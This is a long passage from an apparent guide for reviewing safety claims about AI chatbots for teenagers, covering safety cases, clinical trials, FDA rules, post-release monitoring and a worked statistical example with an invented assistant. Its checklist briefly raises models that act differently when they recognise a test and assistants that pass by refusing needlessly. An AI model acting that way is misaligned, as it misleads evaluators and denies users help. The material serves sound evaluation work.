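Outside testers face this problem too. Mock and colleagues tested most chatbots through developers' technical interfaces, and had to approximate the instructions for teenagers because many companies keep theirs secret. OpenAI could fairly object that the results do not describe ChatGPT for Teens, but it is well placed to publish results that do. Liao and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the public apps, but their results describe those apps between May and July 2026. Companies update companion apps without public version numbers, so it is hard to tell which later versions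 the results still apply to.

A company must also have its evidence when it makes the claim. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and released Astra on 3 September. Astra's scores therefore cannot support what OpenAI said on launch day about an earlier model, but they can help support the same claim when OpenAI repeats it about a product that runs on Astra.

### Linking the tests to the claim

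A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants, railways and other dangerous systems. The format is useful here because a company has to explain how its test scores support its safety claim.

OpenAI says the safeguards in its teen product are "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content. To support this claim as a parent would understand it, OpenAI would need to show that its tests cover the kinds of content parents worry about and use conversations that resemble those of real teenagers. It would also need a grader that reliably identifies harmful replies. Finally, it would need to show that the finished teen product gives far fewer harmful replies than the adult product, that teenagers actually receive the teen product, and that updates do not undo the difference.

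OpenAI's card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both with the protections for minors switched on. This comparison shows progress from one model to the next, but not how much the protections themselves reduce exposure. SAFE-Teen comes closer to measuring that effect because it compares the same chatbots with and without instructions for teenagers. Its results suggest that such instructions can greatly reduce some kinds of harm and leave others unchanged. OpenAI could test the effect of its own protections by giving the same test conversations to its adult and teen products and publishing both sets of results.

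A weakness of safety cases is that the company writes the argument and may leave out a step it cannot support. A reviewer should list the ways the claim could fail before reading the company's argument. If the list includes teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults, and the company never addresses them, the reviewer has found a gap that no pass rate would reveal.

### A checklist for the reviewer

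Some of the questions below matter more than others. A test of the wrong harm or the wrong product cannot support the claim, however well the company ran it. For other faults, the company should narrow the claim or repeat part of the test.

| Question | What a "no" means |
|---|---|
| Does the scoring rule cover the harm that the claim is about? | The score supports some other claim, and the company needs a new test |
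| Did the tester use the product as customers receive it? | The result describes a model or an imitation, and someone must repeat the test on the product |
| Did the company have results for the current version when it made the claim? | The claim lacked support from this test on that day, even if later results are good |
| Do the conversations resemble those of the users the claim addresses, including long ones and ones where the user refuses help? | The company should limit the claim to the uses it tested |
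| Does the test include fresh cases that nobody chose because an earlier model failed them? | The company may be overstating its improvement |
| Does the rule penalise missed warning signs and needless refusals as well as harmful content? | An assistant could pass by saying very little |
| Do clinicians agree with one another, and with the automated grader, about which replies fail? | Small differences in score mean nothing, and clinicians should mark a sample again |
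| Does the company report results separately for each serious harm? | A good average may hide frequent failures with suicidal users |
| Is the test large enough for the failure rate the company states? | The company cannot state that rate |
| Has anyone checked whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test? | The score may be too high, and the reviewer should ask for a comparison with real conversations |
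| Has someone with no stake in the result designed or repeated the test? | The score may be right, but the reviewer should ask for the transcripts before relying on it |
| Is the claim only about what the assistant says? | Even a perfect score is not enough, and the company also needs evidence about what happens to the people who use it |

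## Judging studies of people and monitoring after release

Tests of an assistant's replies don't measure what happens to users afterward, so finding out whether it helps or harms them requires studying the users themselves. Suppose a sixteen-year-old writes that she can't see the point of going on, and the assistant responds kindly and gives her the number of a crisis line. Most graders would pass that reply, but she may not call, or she may feel brushed off and never raise the subject with anyone again. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that chatbots' built-in responses to distress, such as refusals and crisis referrals, may protect developers without meeting adolescents' immediate needs.

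### Trials with adults

Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had been developing since 2019, in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). They randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it unprompted for four more. At four and eight weeks, the Therabot group had improved significantly more than the waiting-list group.

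Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures compare users' symptoms and concerns with their own at the start of the trial. People often join a study when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt somewhat better two months later anyway. Therabot's effect is the difference between its users' improvement and the control group's, so an advertisement that credited the app with the whole 51% would probably exaggerate.

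A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. Part of Therabot's advantage may come from attention or hope, which a different app could also provide. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of chatbot trials, found an average effect on anxiety of 0.28 standard deviations against passive comparison groups and 0.18 against active ones, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

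Staff in the Therabot trial read all the messages in near real time, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies from the software. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a clinical team, and a company that sold the app without the team would be selling an untested product. Heinz himself said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

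A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ordinary chatbot use, not therapy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

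On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. OpenAI could not use this result to claim that ChatGPT reduces loneliness.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so long conversations may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot for longer. The participants were about 40 years old on average and used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about a fifteen-year-old who uses it for two hours every night.

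### The newer studies

Several studies published in 2026 fill some of these gaps. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design can separate the benefit of a specialised product from that of talking to any capable chatbot, though the researchers describe the study as a pilot.

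Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of the Flourish wellness app at several institutions, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it. The other three led recruitment and data collection, which is a safeguard, but a reviewer would still want to know who analysed the data.

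*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. This null result is an average, so it could hide harm to a few of the mothers.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. It was not a randomised trial, and only 439 of the 1,182 people who took the first survey returned about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the dropouts, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who did not return. The study does not prove that Character.AI harms its users, but it is a good reason to doubt a claim that long use is safe. A company making that claim should have to answer the study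 with better data.

Pooled results from the trials are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a moderate average benefit for depression across ten studies, but none for anxiety across eight. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* separated chatbots that follow fixed rules from those built on language models, and found that robust evidence was still lacking for the language-model chatbots.

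### Adolescents and people at high risk

The evidence on adolescents is thinner. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found small to moderate benefits for adolescents and young adults, but the combined result may not hold for a thirteen-year-old. In a review limited to adolescents, *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, most of the AI tools supported human-supervised care, and it was uncertain whether short-term improvements lasted. Two studies in the review asked adolescents about general AI tools, but they were surveys of attitudes, and the review does not count them as evidence about health.

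*Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* describes a planned trial that would enrol 330 adolescents with symptoms of addiction to games or social media. Half would get educational material and five weeks of coaching from a chatbot on WhatsApp, and the rest would get only the material. Unlike the Therabot trial, it includes a follow-up after three months and an active comparison group. It could show whether this coaching helps with these problems, but not whether an assistant that discusses any topic at any hour is safe for teenagers in general.

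Researchers often exclude the people a safety claim most needs to cover. Therabot's registration, listed by Veeva as *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, excluded anyone under 18 and anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Another registered trial, listed by Veeva as *therapy and tech study*, tests chatbots such as ChatGPT alongside ordinary therapy and excludes anyone ever hospitalized for suicidality. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* describes such exclusions as common in chatbot research.

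There are good ethical reasons to exclude suicidal people from a trial, since researchers should not expose them to an untested product. But if the company later advertises the product to everyone, people in crisis will use it without the trial's supervision. Screening is also imperfect. The Therabot trial screened out people already in treatment for suicidality, yet some participants still expressed suicidal thoughts during the trial. Whenever a company cites a trial, it should describe who took part, and it needs separate evidence before it extends the claim to anyone the trial left out.

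Results do not transfer easily between products either, even when both are therapy chatbots. Jacobson, the Therabot study's senior author, has said that the team first trained models on messages from peer-support forums and on psychotherapy transcripts, but those versions gave unsafe or ineffective responses. The team then wrote its own training conversations with the help of experts to train the version used in the trial. If one laboratory's chatbots can differ that much, another company cannot use Therabot's results as evidence for its general assistant.

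### The line between wellness products and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, a stricter system than advertising law. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, among other medical purposes. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) explains that the law excludes software intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any disease.

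The category therefore depends heavily on what the company claims about its product. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a device. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to promote relaxation or manage stress among the FDA's examples of wellness claims. A company can avoid the FDA's review by choosing the milder wording, but its advertising still needs evidence.

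Users do not stay within these categories. At a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025, the health researcher Diana Zuckerman argued that the categories overlap and that vulnerable people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, disagreed, arguing that existing rules already deal with the main risks of such products. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records both positions and notes that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them a generative product for mental health.

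The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Members wanted stronger comparisons than waiting lists, few exclusions, and measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms. They also wanted developers to report how often the product misses a safety emergency. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision, which would loosen in steps. For a version sold without a prescription, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

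The committee set a much higher standard for patients aged 21 and under. It called for large, well-controlled trials involving specialists in children's mental health, with separate designs for different stages of development. Members were very uncomfortable with young people using such a product without a prescription or a clinician.

The committee's advice to the FDA is not binding. Two months later, the agency issued *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that replaced its 2019 policy on low-risk products. That guidance is also non-binding, and it covers products that promote a healthy lifestyle, so it does not settle what trials a therapy chatbot needs.

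The committee's advice may matter more in an advertising case. One of the Pfizer factors is the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable, and the committee, a panel of experts, has publicly stated what evidence it would want to see. A developer could fairly answer that the committee was discussing treatment for depression, not a homework helper. That answer is weaker if the developer also advertises how well its assistant responds to teenagers in distress.

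### Evidence from real use

After release, a product reaches people whom no trial would have enrolled. Monitoring can reveal harms that earlier studies missed, but no method detects every harm. The more informative methods usually intrude further on users' privacy.

Incident reports are the cheapest source of evidence. A parent, doctor or user tells the company that something went wrong, and the company investigates. Serious reports deserve attention even when they are few, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A parent who has never seen the conversations cannot report them, and reports may double after a news story even if the product has not changed. Reporting does not reduce other users' privacy, but investigating a report means reading one person's conversations, perhaps those of a child who never agreed to it.

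Companies can also count how often an assistant refers someone to a crisis line. A rise in this number could mean that more users are in distress, that the company has made its detector more sensitive, or that the product has more users. The count doesn't show whether anyone got help. A company could learn more by asking consenting users a day or two later whether they contacted the crisis line and whether it helped. Unlike a total count, this follow-up requires the company to keep a record of who seemed suicidal, which could do great damage if it leaked.

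Alerts have a similar weakness. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed a call under the study's rules. This is good evidence that staff responded quickly, but it doesn't show how many people were in danger without triggering an alert.

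A company that promises protections for teenagers also has to monitor how well it recognises them. Suppose a product has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its age-prediction system recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The system classifies 94.5% of users correctly, but 10,000 minors get the adult version and 45,000 adults get the teen version. Some of those adults will hand over identity documents to get out of it.

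To measure these errors, the company has to know some users' true ages. It could check the identity documents of volunteers, but users who lied about their age to avoid the restrictions are unlikely to volunteer. Checking everyone would give better figures, but the company would have to collect identity documents from millions of people, including those who only want help with an essay.

Reading a sample of conversations is the most direct check, and the most intrusive. The sample has to include conversations that the company's detector did not flag. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find that 400 of those were harmful. They then read 3,000 of the others, chosen at random, and find one more harmful conversation. The best estimate is that the detector missed about 330 harmful conversations and caught a little over half. But because that estimate rests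 on a single case, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 1,850. The company would have to read far more private conversations to narrow that range.

The company can reduce the intrusion by asking for consent, removing names before anyone reads the text, and limiting access to trained staff. Researchers from MIT told the FDA's committee that they test chatbots with simulated users, which avoids using patients' data. But simulated users can't replace real ones here, because the aim is to find out what real people do. Asking for consent also creates a problem, because teenagers with the most to hide may be the least likely to agree.

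### Utah's staged checks

Utah offers an example of how to release a risky product while still learning about it. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot began that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

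The pilot also limits risk by covering only adults, excluding severe acne and oral medicines, and letting the AI choose only from treatments approved in advance (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The pilot ends in October 2027. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked whether the product is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, which a state cannot waive.

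The early stages are better at protecting patients than at proving safety. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for an AI assistant talking with suicidal teenagers, where it would mean a dangerous reply to six in every thousand.

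The effect of a review requirement also depends on what is counted. Utah's earlier pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Under the second version, physicians would still have to check antidepressant renewals even after reviewing 250 for blood-pressure tablets. A chatbot developer should likewise count conversations about self-harm separately.

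A developer could copy the method with a few hundred families who agree to take part. Having clinicians approve each reply before a teenager sees it would make the product too slow to be useful, but they could read conversations the same day, as Therabot's staff did. The developer should also decide beforehand what results would stop the rollout. Otherwise the product may move to lighter checks just because enough people have used it. The developer also needs to follow early users for months, because dependence on a chatbot, unlike a bad prescription that a doctor can inspect as a single decision, may not be visible in any one conversation.

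### When the model changes

When a developer replaces a model, earlier studies remain accurate about the old version, but customers can no longer use that version. The new version may well be safer, but Anthropic's results in 2025 and 2026 included both large improvements and some regressions in how its models discussed suicide, so a company cannot assume that newer is better. Until it has checked, the safety claim on its website may lack a reasonable basis, even if the wording has not changed.

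Speakers at the FDA's committee disagreed about whether anyone can evaluate systems that change constantly. Zuckerman called it nearly impossible, especially for an agency short of staff. Jacobson thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. The agency already has a similar tool, the "predetermined change control plan", which covers a device's future updates in advance. A company could write such a plan for its advertising claims, listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each would require. The table shows what the plan might contain.

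| Change | Retesting before the company repeats the claim |
|---|---|
| New wording in the assistant's instructions | Repeat the tests of replies on the finished product, including long conversations |
| New setting for safety alerts | Measure missed emergencies and false alarms again at that setting |
| New model | Repeat all the tests of replies, then release it in stages and compare its users with those of the old version |
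| New way of using the product, such as voice or memory | Do all of the above and run a new study of people, because the earlier participants never used the feature |
| New group of users, such as younger children | Run new tests and new studies with that group |

Voice belongs in the table because Fang and colleagues found different outcomes for people who spoke to ChatGPT and people who typed. Repeating every long trial for each new model would be impractical, but a shorter comparison of the old and new versions can help show whether the earlier trial's results apply to the current product. Woebot Health, the maker of another therapy chatbot, used a design that would suit this comparison. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes how researchers randomly gave 160 adults either the company's existing rule-based chatbot or the same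 product with generative AI added, without telling them which they had.

That trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up, so it could detect only problems that are common and appear quickly. This kind of bridging study also assumes researchers know which features made the original product safe. If Therabot worked because its users felt it did not judge them, a new version could give equally correct advice and still lose the effect. The bigger the change, the weaker the link to the original evidence, and at some point the company needs a new trial.

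If a company wants to update its model faster than it can retest, it can temporarily withdraw the broad claim or state which version it tested and when. It can also keep teenagers on the tested version while adults receive the new one, though this is a bad choice if early results suggest that the new model handles a crisis better.

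## A worked example: is this assistant safe for teenagers?

Larkspur is an invented AI assistant for people aged 13 to 17. It helps with homework and talks about anything else they bring up. Its developer advertises it to parents as "safe for teenagers, even in difficult moments". A reviewer at a consumer-protection agency has to decide whether the developer had enough evidence for that claim when the advertisement first ran. All the facts about Larkspur are invented, but the formulas and studies cited below are real.

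A parent would probably take the first half of the claim to mean that a child can use Larkspur every day without serious harm, and the second half to mean that this remains true if the child is suicidal. That puts the claim in the last row of the scale of claims and proof, which requires large tests, studies of teenagers in crisis and monitoring of real use.

Before opening the developer's file, the reviewer decides that serious failures must occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with suicidal teenagers. A serious failure is a conversation in which Larkspur encourages self-harm, gives a method, or never directs the teenager to a crisis line. No regulator has set such a limit, and someone could reasonably argue for a stricter one.

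The file contains two tests, both run on the finished product before the advertisement appeared. In the crisis test, simulated teenagers said outright that they were thinking of suicide. Clinicians read all 1,000 conversations and found no serious failures. In the second test, a language model graded 10,000 everyday conversations. The file would satisfy several items on the evidence checklist, but it contains no studies of teenagers and no data from real use.

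### What zero failures in 1,000 conversations can show

Suppose first that the 1,000 crisis conversations are independent, so that the result of one reveals nothing about the next. If a share *p* of all such conversations would fail, each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all 1,000 pass with probability (1 − *p*)^1000. The reviewer looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

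(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 1,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In general, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from new endoscopic operations.

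At a million such conversations a week, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 serious failures a week. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point, that "zero is not a rate", about safety tests in which 2,000 runs typically produce no failure.

The result is some evidence that Larkspur is safe, because an assistant that failed in 1% of such conversations would have almost no chance of passing 1,000 in a row. But an assistant that failed on average once in 1,000 conversations would still pass the whole test 37% of the time. If its developer ran the test three times and reported only the best run, the chance of reporting no failures would rise to 75%. The reviewer should therefore ask for the results of every run, including those from before the developer fixed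 any problems.

Supporting a claim of "fewer than 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 independent conversations without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 29,956. With one failure, the test would need about 47,400 conversations. Even a product safer than the limit can fail the smaller test. If Larkspur's true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the reviewer's limit, it would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 conversations. A developer who is confident in the product should therefore plan a larger test that allows for a few failures.

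Researchers have looked for methods that need fewer test messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test message was to produce a bad reply, then used the riskiest messages to predict the risk in much larger samples. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts could warn a developer of trouble before launch, but they are too imprecise to support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 10,000".

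The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 100 of Larkspur's test conversations involved a thirteen-year-old, the upper limit for thirteen-year-olds is 3%, ten times the limit for the whole test.

### Fifty scenarios, run twenty times each

The developer wrote 50 crisis scenarios and ran each one 20 times, so the 1,000 runs do not cover 1,000 different crises. If Larkspur responds well to a boy who has quarrelled with his father, it will probably do so again on the next run, so the twentieth run adds much less information than a new scenario would.

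Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. Suppose it is 0.3. The standard correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965, divides the sample by a "design effect":

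1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 1,000 conversations then carry about as much information as 149 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 6.7). By the rule of three, the upper limit rises to 3/149, or about 2%. At a million conversations a week, there could be up to 20,000 serious failures weekly.

Kaur warns that this method is only approximate and recommends a model that accounts for the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each scenario its own failure rate and produces an upper limit of about 1% for Larkspur. If every run of a scenario gave the same result, the developer would effectively have only 50 trials, and the upper limit would be about 6%. A single figure of 2% is reasonable, but even 1% is 100 times the reviewer's limit.

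If the test produces no failures, the developer cannot calculate the correlation from it and has to use an estimate from elsewhere, perhaps from an older version of the assistant that failed more often. In other kinds of test the correlation can be much higher than 0.3. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, found correlations of about 0.9 among questions built from the same rule, which reduced its effective sample to about 130. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had models judge the same answers ten times each, and found that on one set of questions the ten judgments gave less information than two independent ones.

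Repeating a scenario is still useful, since a model may refuse a dangerous request once and comply the next time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores on a brief test could have quite different failure rates when asked the same things many times. But repetition only measures how reliably Larkspur handles those 50 crises, and the advertisement's claim covers every difficult moment a teenager might have.

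Anthropic's published report on Claude 2, an older model, shows how hard it can be to tell what a developer counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model did worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive individual responses, and the report does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

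The 50 scenarios are also narrow. The teenager always states the danger outright, so Larkspur's developer has tested only the kind of crisis in which chatbots have improved most. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes significant improvement in how chatbots respond to direct statements such as "I want to end it". It also describes a test in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional thirteen-year-old struggling with self-harm.

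### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

In the everyday test, the grader flagged 3% of the 10,000 conversations as breaking the developer's rules for teenagers. To check the grader, clinicians judged a separate set of 600 conversations, marking 100 as failures and 500 as good. The grader caught 80 of the failures (80%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the good conversations (1%).

The 3% therefore includes some false alarms and leaves out some real failures. If the true failure rate is *t*, the grader flags 0.80 × *t* of all conversations correctly and 0.01 × (1 − *t*) by mistake. Setting the total equal to 0.03 and solving for *t* gives:

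*t* = (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.025

The true rate is about 2.5%, or 253 of the 10,000 conversations. The grader caught about 203 of these, missed about 50, and wrongly flagged about 97 good conversations. These errors partly cancel out, so the grader's 3% is close to the true rate, but almost a third of the conversations it flagged were fine.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and gives a formula for its uncertainty. If the conversations are independent, the 95% range for Larkspur's failure rate is about 1.1% to 3.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false alarm rate from only five false alarms. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of good conversations instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate falls to 1.3%. When failures are rare, clinicians need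 to check many good conversations to measure the false alarm rate accurately.

Human graders miss failures too. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. If the clinicians in Larkspur's crisis test would have noticed only 80% of serious failures, the 2% limit rises to 2.5%.

### The risk to one teenager

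A parent cares more about what could happen to one child over a year than about the rate per conversation. Suppose Larkspur fails seriously in 0.1% of difficult conversations, and a girl who confides in it most school nights has 200 of them in a year. If failures are independent, the chance that she gets through all 200 without a serious failure is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so she has about an 18% chance of at least one. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates discussed so far.

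| Serious failures per difficult conversation | Source of the figure | Failures in a million conversations | Chance of at least one in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | The reviewer's limit | 100 | 2% |
| 0.1% | The example above | 1,000 | 18% |
| 0.3% | Upper limit if the 1,000 tests were independent | 3,000 | 45% |
| 2% | Upper limit after correcting for repeated scenarios | 20,000 | 98% |

The failures are probably not independent here either. Jones and colleagues found that risk often comes mainly from the few messages most likely to produce a bad reply, and some teenagers will send far more of those than others. If 1,000 teenagers have 200 difficult conversations each, and 0.1% of those conversations contain a serious failure, there are 200 serious failures in total. If the failures are independent, about 181 of the teenagers experience at least one. But if they all happen to the same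 20 teenagers, those 20 experience ten each on average and the other 980 experience none.

The average rate is the same in both cases. In the second, "18% of heavy users" would be far too high, because only 2% are affected. But the second case may well be worse, since those 20 could be the most unwell teenagers, and each dangerous reply may reinforce the last. A developer can check whether failures are concentrated in a few users by reporting them per simulated user as well as per conversation.

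### How serious the failures are

A single failure rate can mix trivial mistakes with deadly ones. Broadwater counts both gibberish and harmful replies as failures. Mock and colleagues' criteria cover both diagnosing a physical illness and helping to hide a suicide attempt. Even with instructions written for teenagers, the chatbots failed the criterion on physical diagnosis 66% of the time. An overall failure rate could therefore look alarming mainly because chatbots are too willing to diagnose.

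The same uncertainty affects Larkspur's 2.5%. Many parents would accept the risk if every failure was a guess that a tired teenager might be anaemic. But if one failure in a hundred explained how to hide an eating disorder, there would be 250 such replies in every million everyday conversations.

Some evaluators combine minor and serious failures into one score by giving each type a weight. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations Larkspur has 250 minor failures and no serious ones, while a rival has 50 minor and two serious. If a serious failure counts as much as 100 minor ones, both products score 250. The rival scores better if the weight is 50, and Larkspur does if it is 200. Because the result depends on the weight, the reviewer should set a separate limit for each type of failure.

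More severe harms also call for more proof. Kaur considers a regulator who starts out undecided between a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate half as high. If wrongly approving the riskier product would be ten times as bad as delaying the safer one, the regulator needs about 46,000 conversations without a failure, and if it would be 100 times as bad, about 92,000. The 30,000 from the rule of three is therefore closer to a minimum when a mistake could lead to a child's death.

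### Larkspur compared with the alternatives

The developer might reply that no source of help is perfectly safe. This is a fair point about whether Larkspur should exist. It also bears on the claim that Larkspur is safe, because many parents would take "safe" to mean that their child is no worse off for using it. To judge that, the reviewer has to know what the child would do without Larkspur.

Without Larkspur, some teenagers would have nobody to talk to. Schleider and Morris note that many adolescents cannot get in-person therapy on their own. Other teenagers would have told a parent. Suppose 1,000 distressed teenagers start using Larkspur, and 300 of them would otherwise have told an adult. If Larkspur persuades 80 of the other 700 to tell an adult, but 50 of the 300 confide only in Larkspur, then 330 tell an adult. The group gains overall, but 50 teenagers lose help they would otherwise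 have had. Neither of Larkspur's tests can supply these numbers, because the tests use simulated teenagers, who have no real parents to tell or keep things from.

A search engine is a more demanding comparison than no help. It can lead a teenager to dangerous pages, but it usually shows several sources and doesn't behave like a friend. To support the claim that Larkspur is safer than searching the web, the developer would have to ask teenagers to use each tool for the same problems and compare what they read and did next.

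Comparisons with rival chatbots are easier to run, but a developer can choose weak rivals. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Pediatricians rated the responses appropriate in 25 of 30 conversations with general assistants but only 10 of 45 with companion chatbots. Larkspur could beat most of the companion chatbots and still be worse than the assistant already on a child's phone. In tests by Mock and colleagues of general assistants given instructions for teenagers, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for one version of Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

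Comparisons based on few cases can easily mislead. In *PresenceBench* (2026), one way of running language models produced 6 safety failures in 72 cases, and another produced 1. The difference could be due to chance, and the paper draws no conclusion from it, but an advertiser might call the second six times safer. Kaur calculates that if one product fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both products the same questions and comparing them question by question, which usually gives a more precise result.

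The grader can also favor one product. Suppose it flags 3% of a rival's everyday conversations, just as it did Larkspur's, but catches only half of the rival's failures because they sound more polite. The rival's true failure rate is then about 4.1%, compared with Larkspur's 2.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which using one correction for two models made the better one look worse. Clinicians therefore need to check the grader separately on each product.

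### The reviewer's finding

The reviewer's written finding might read as follows.

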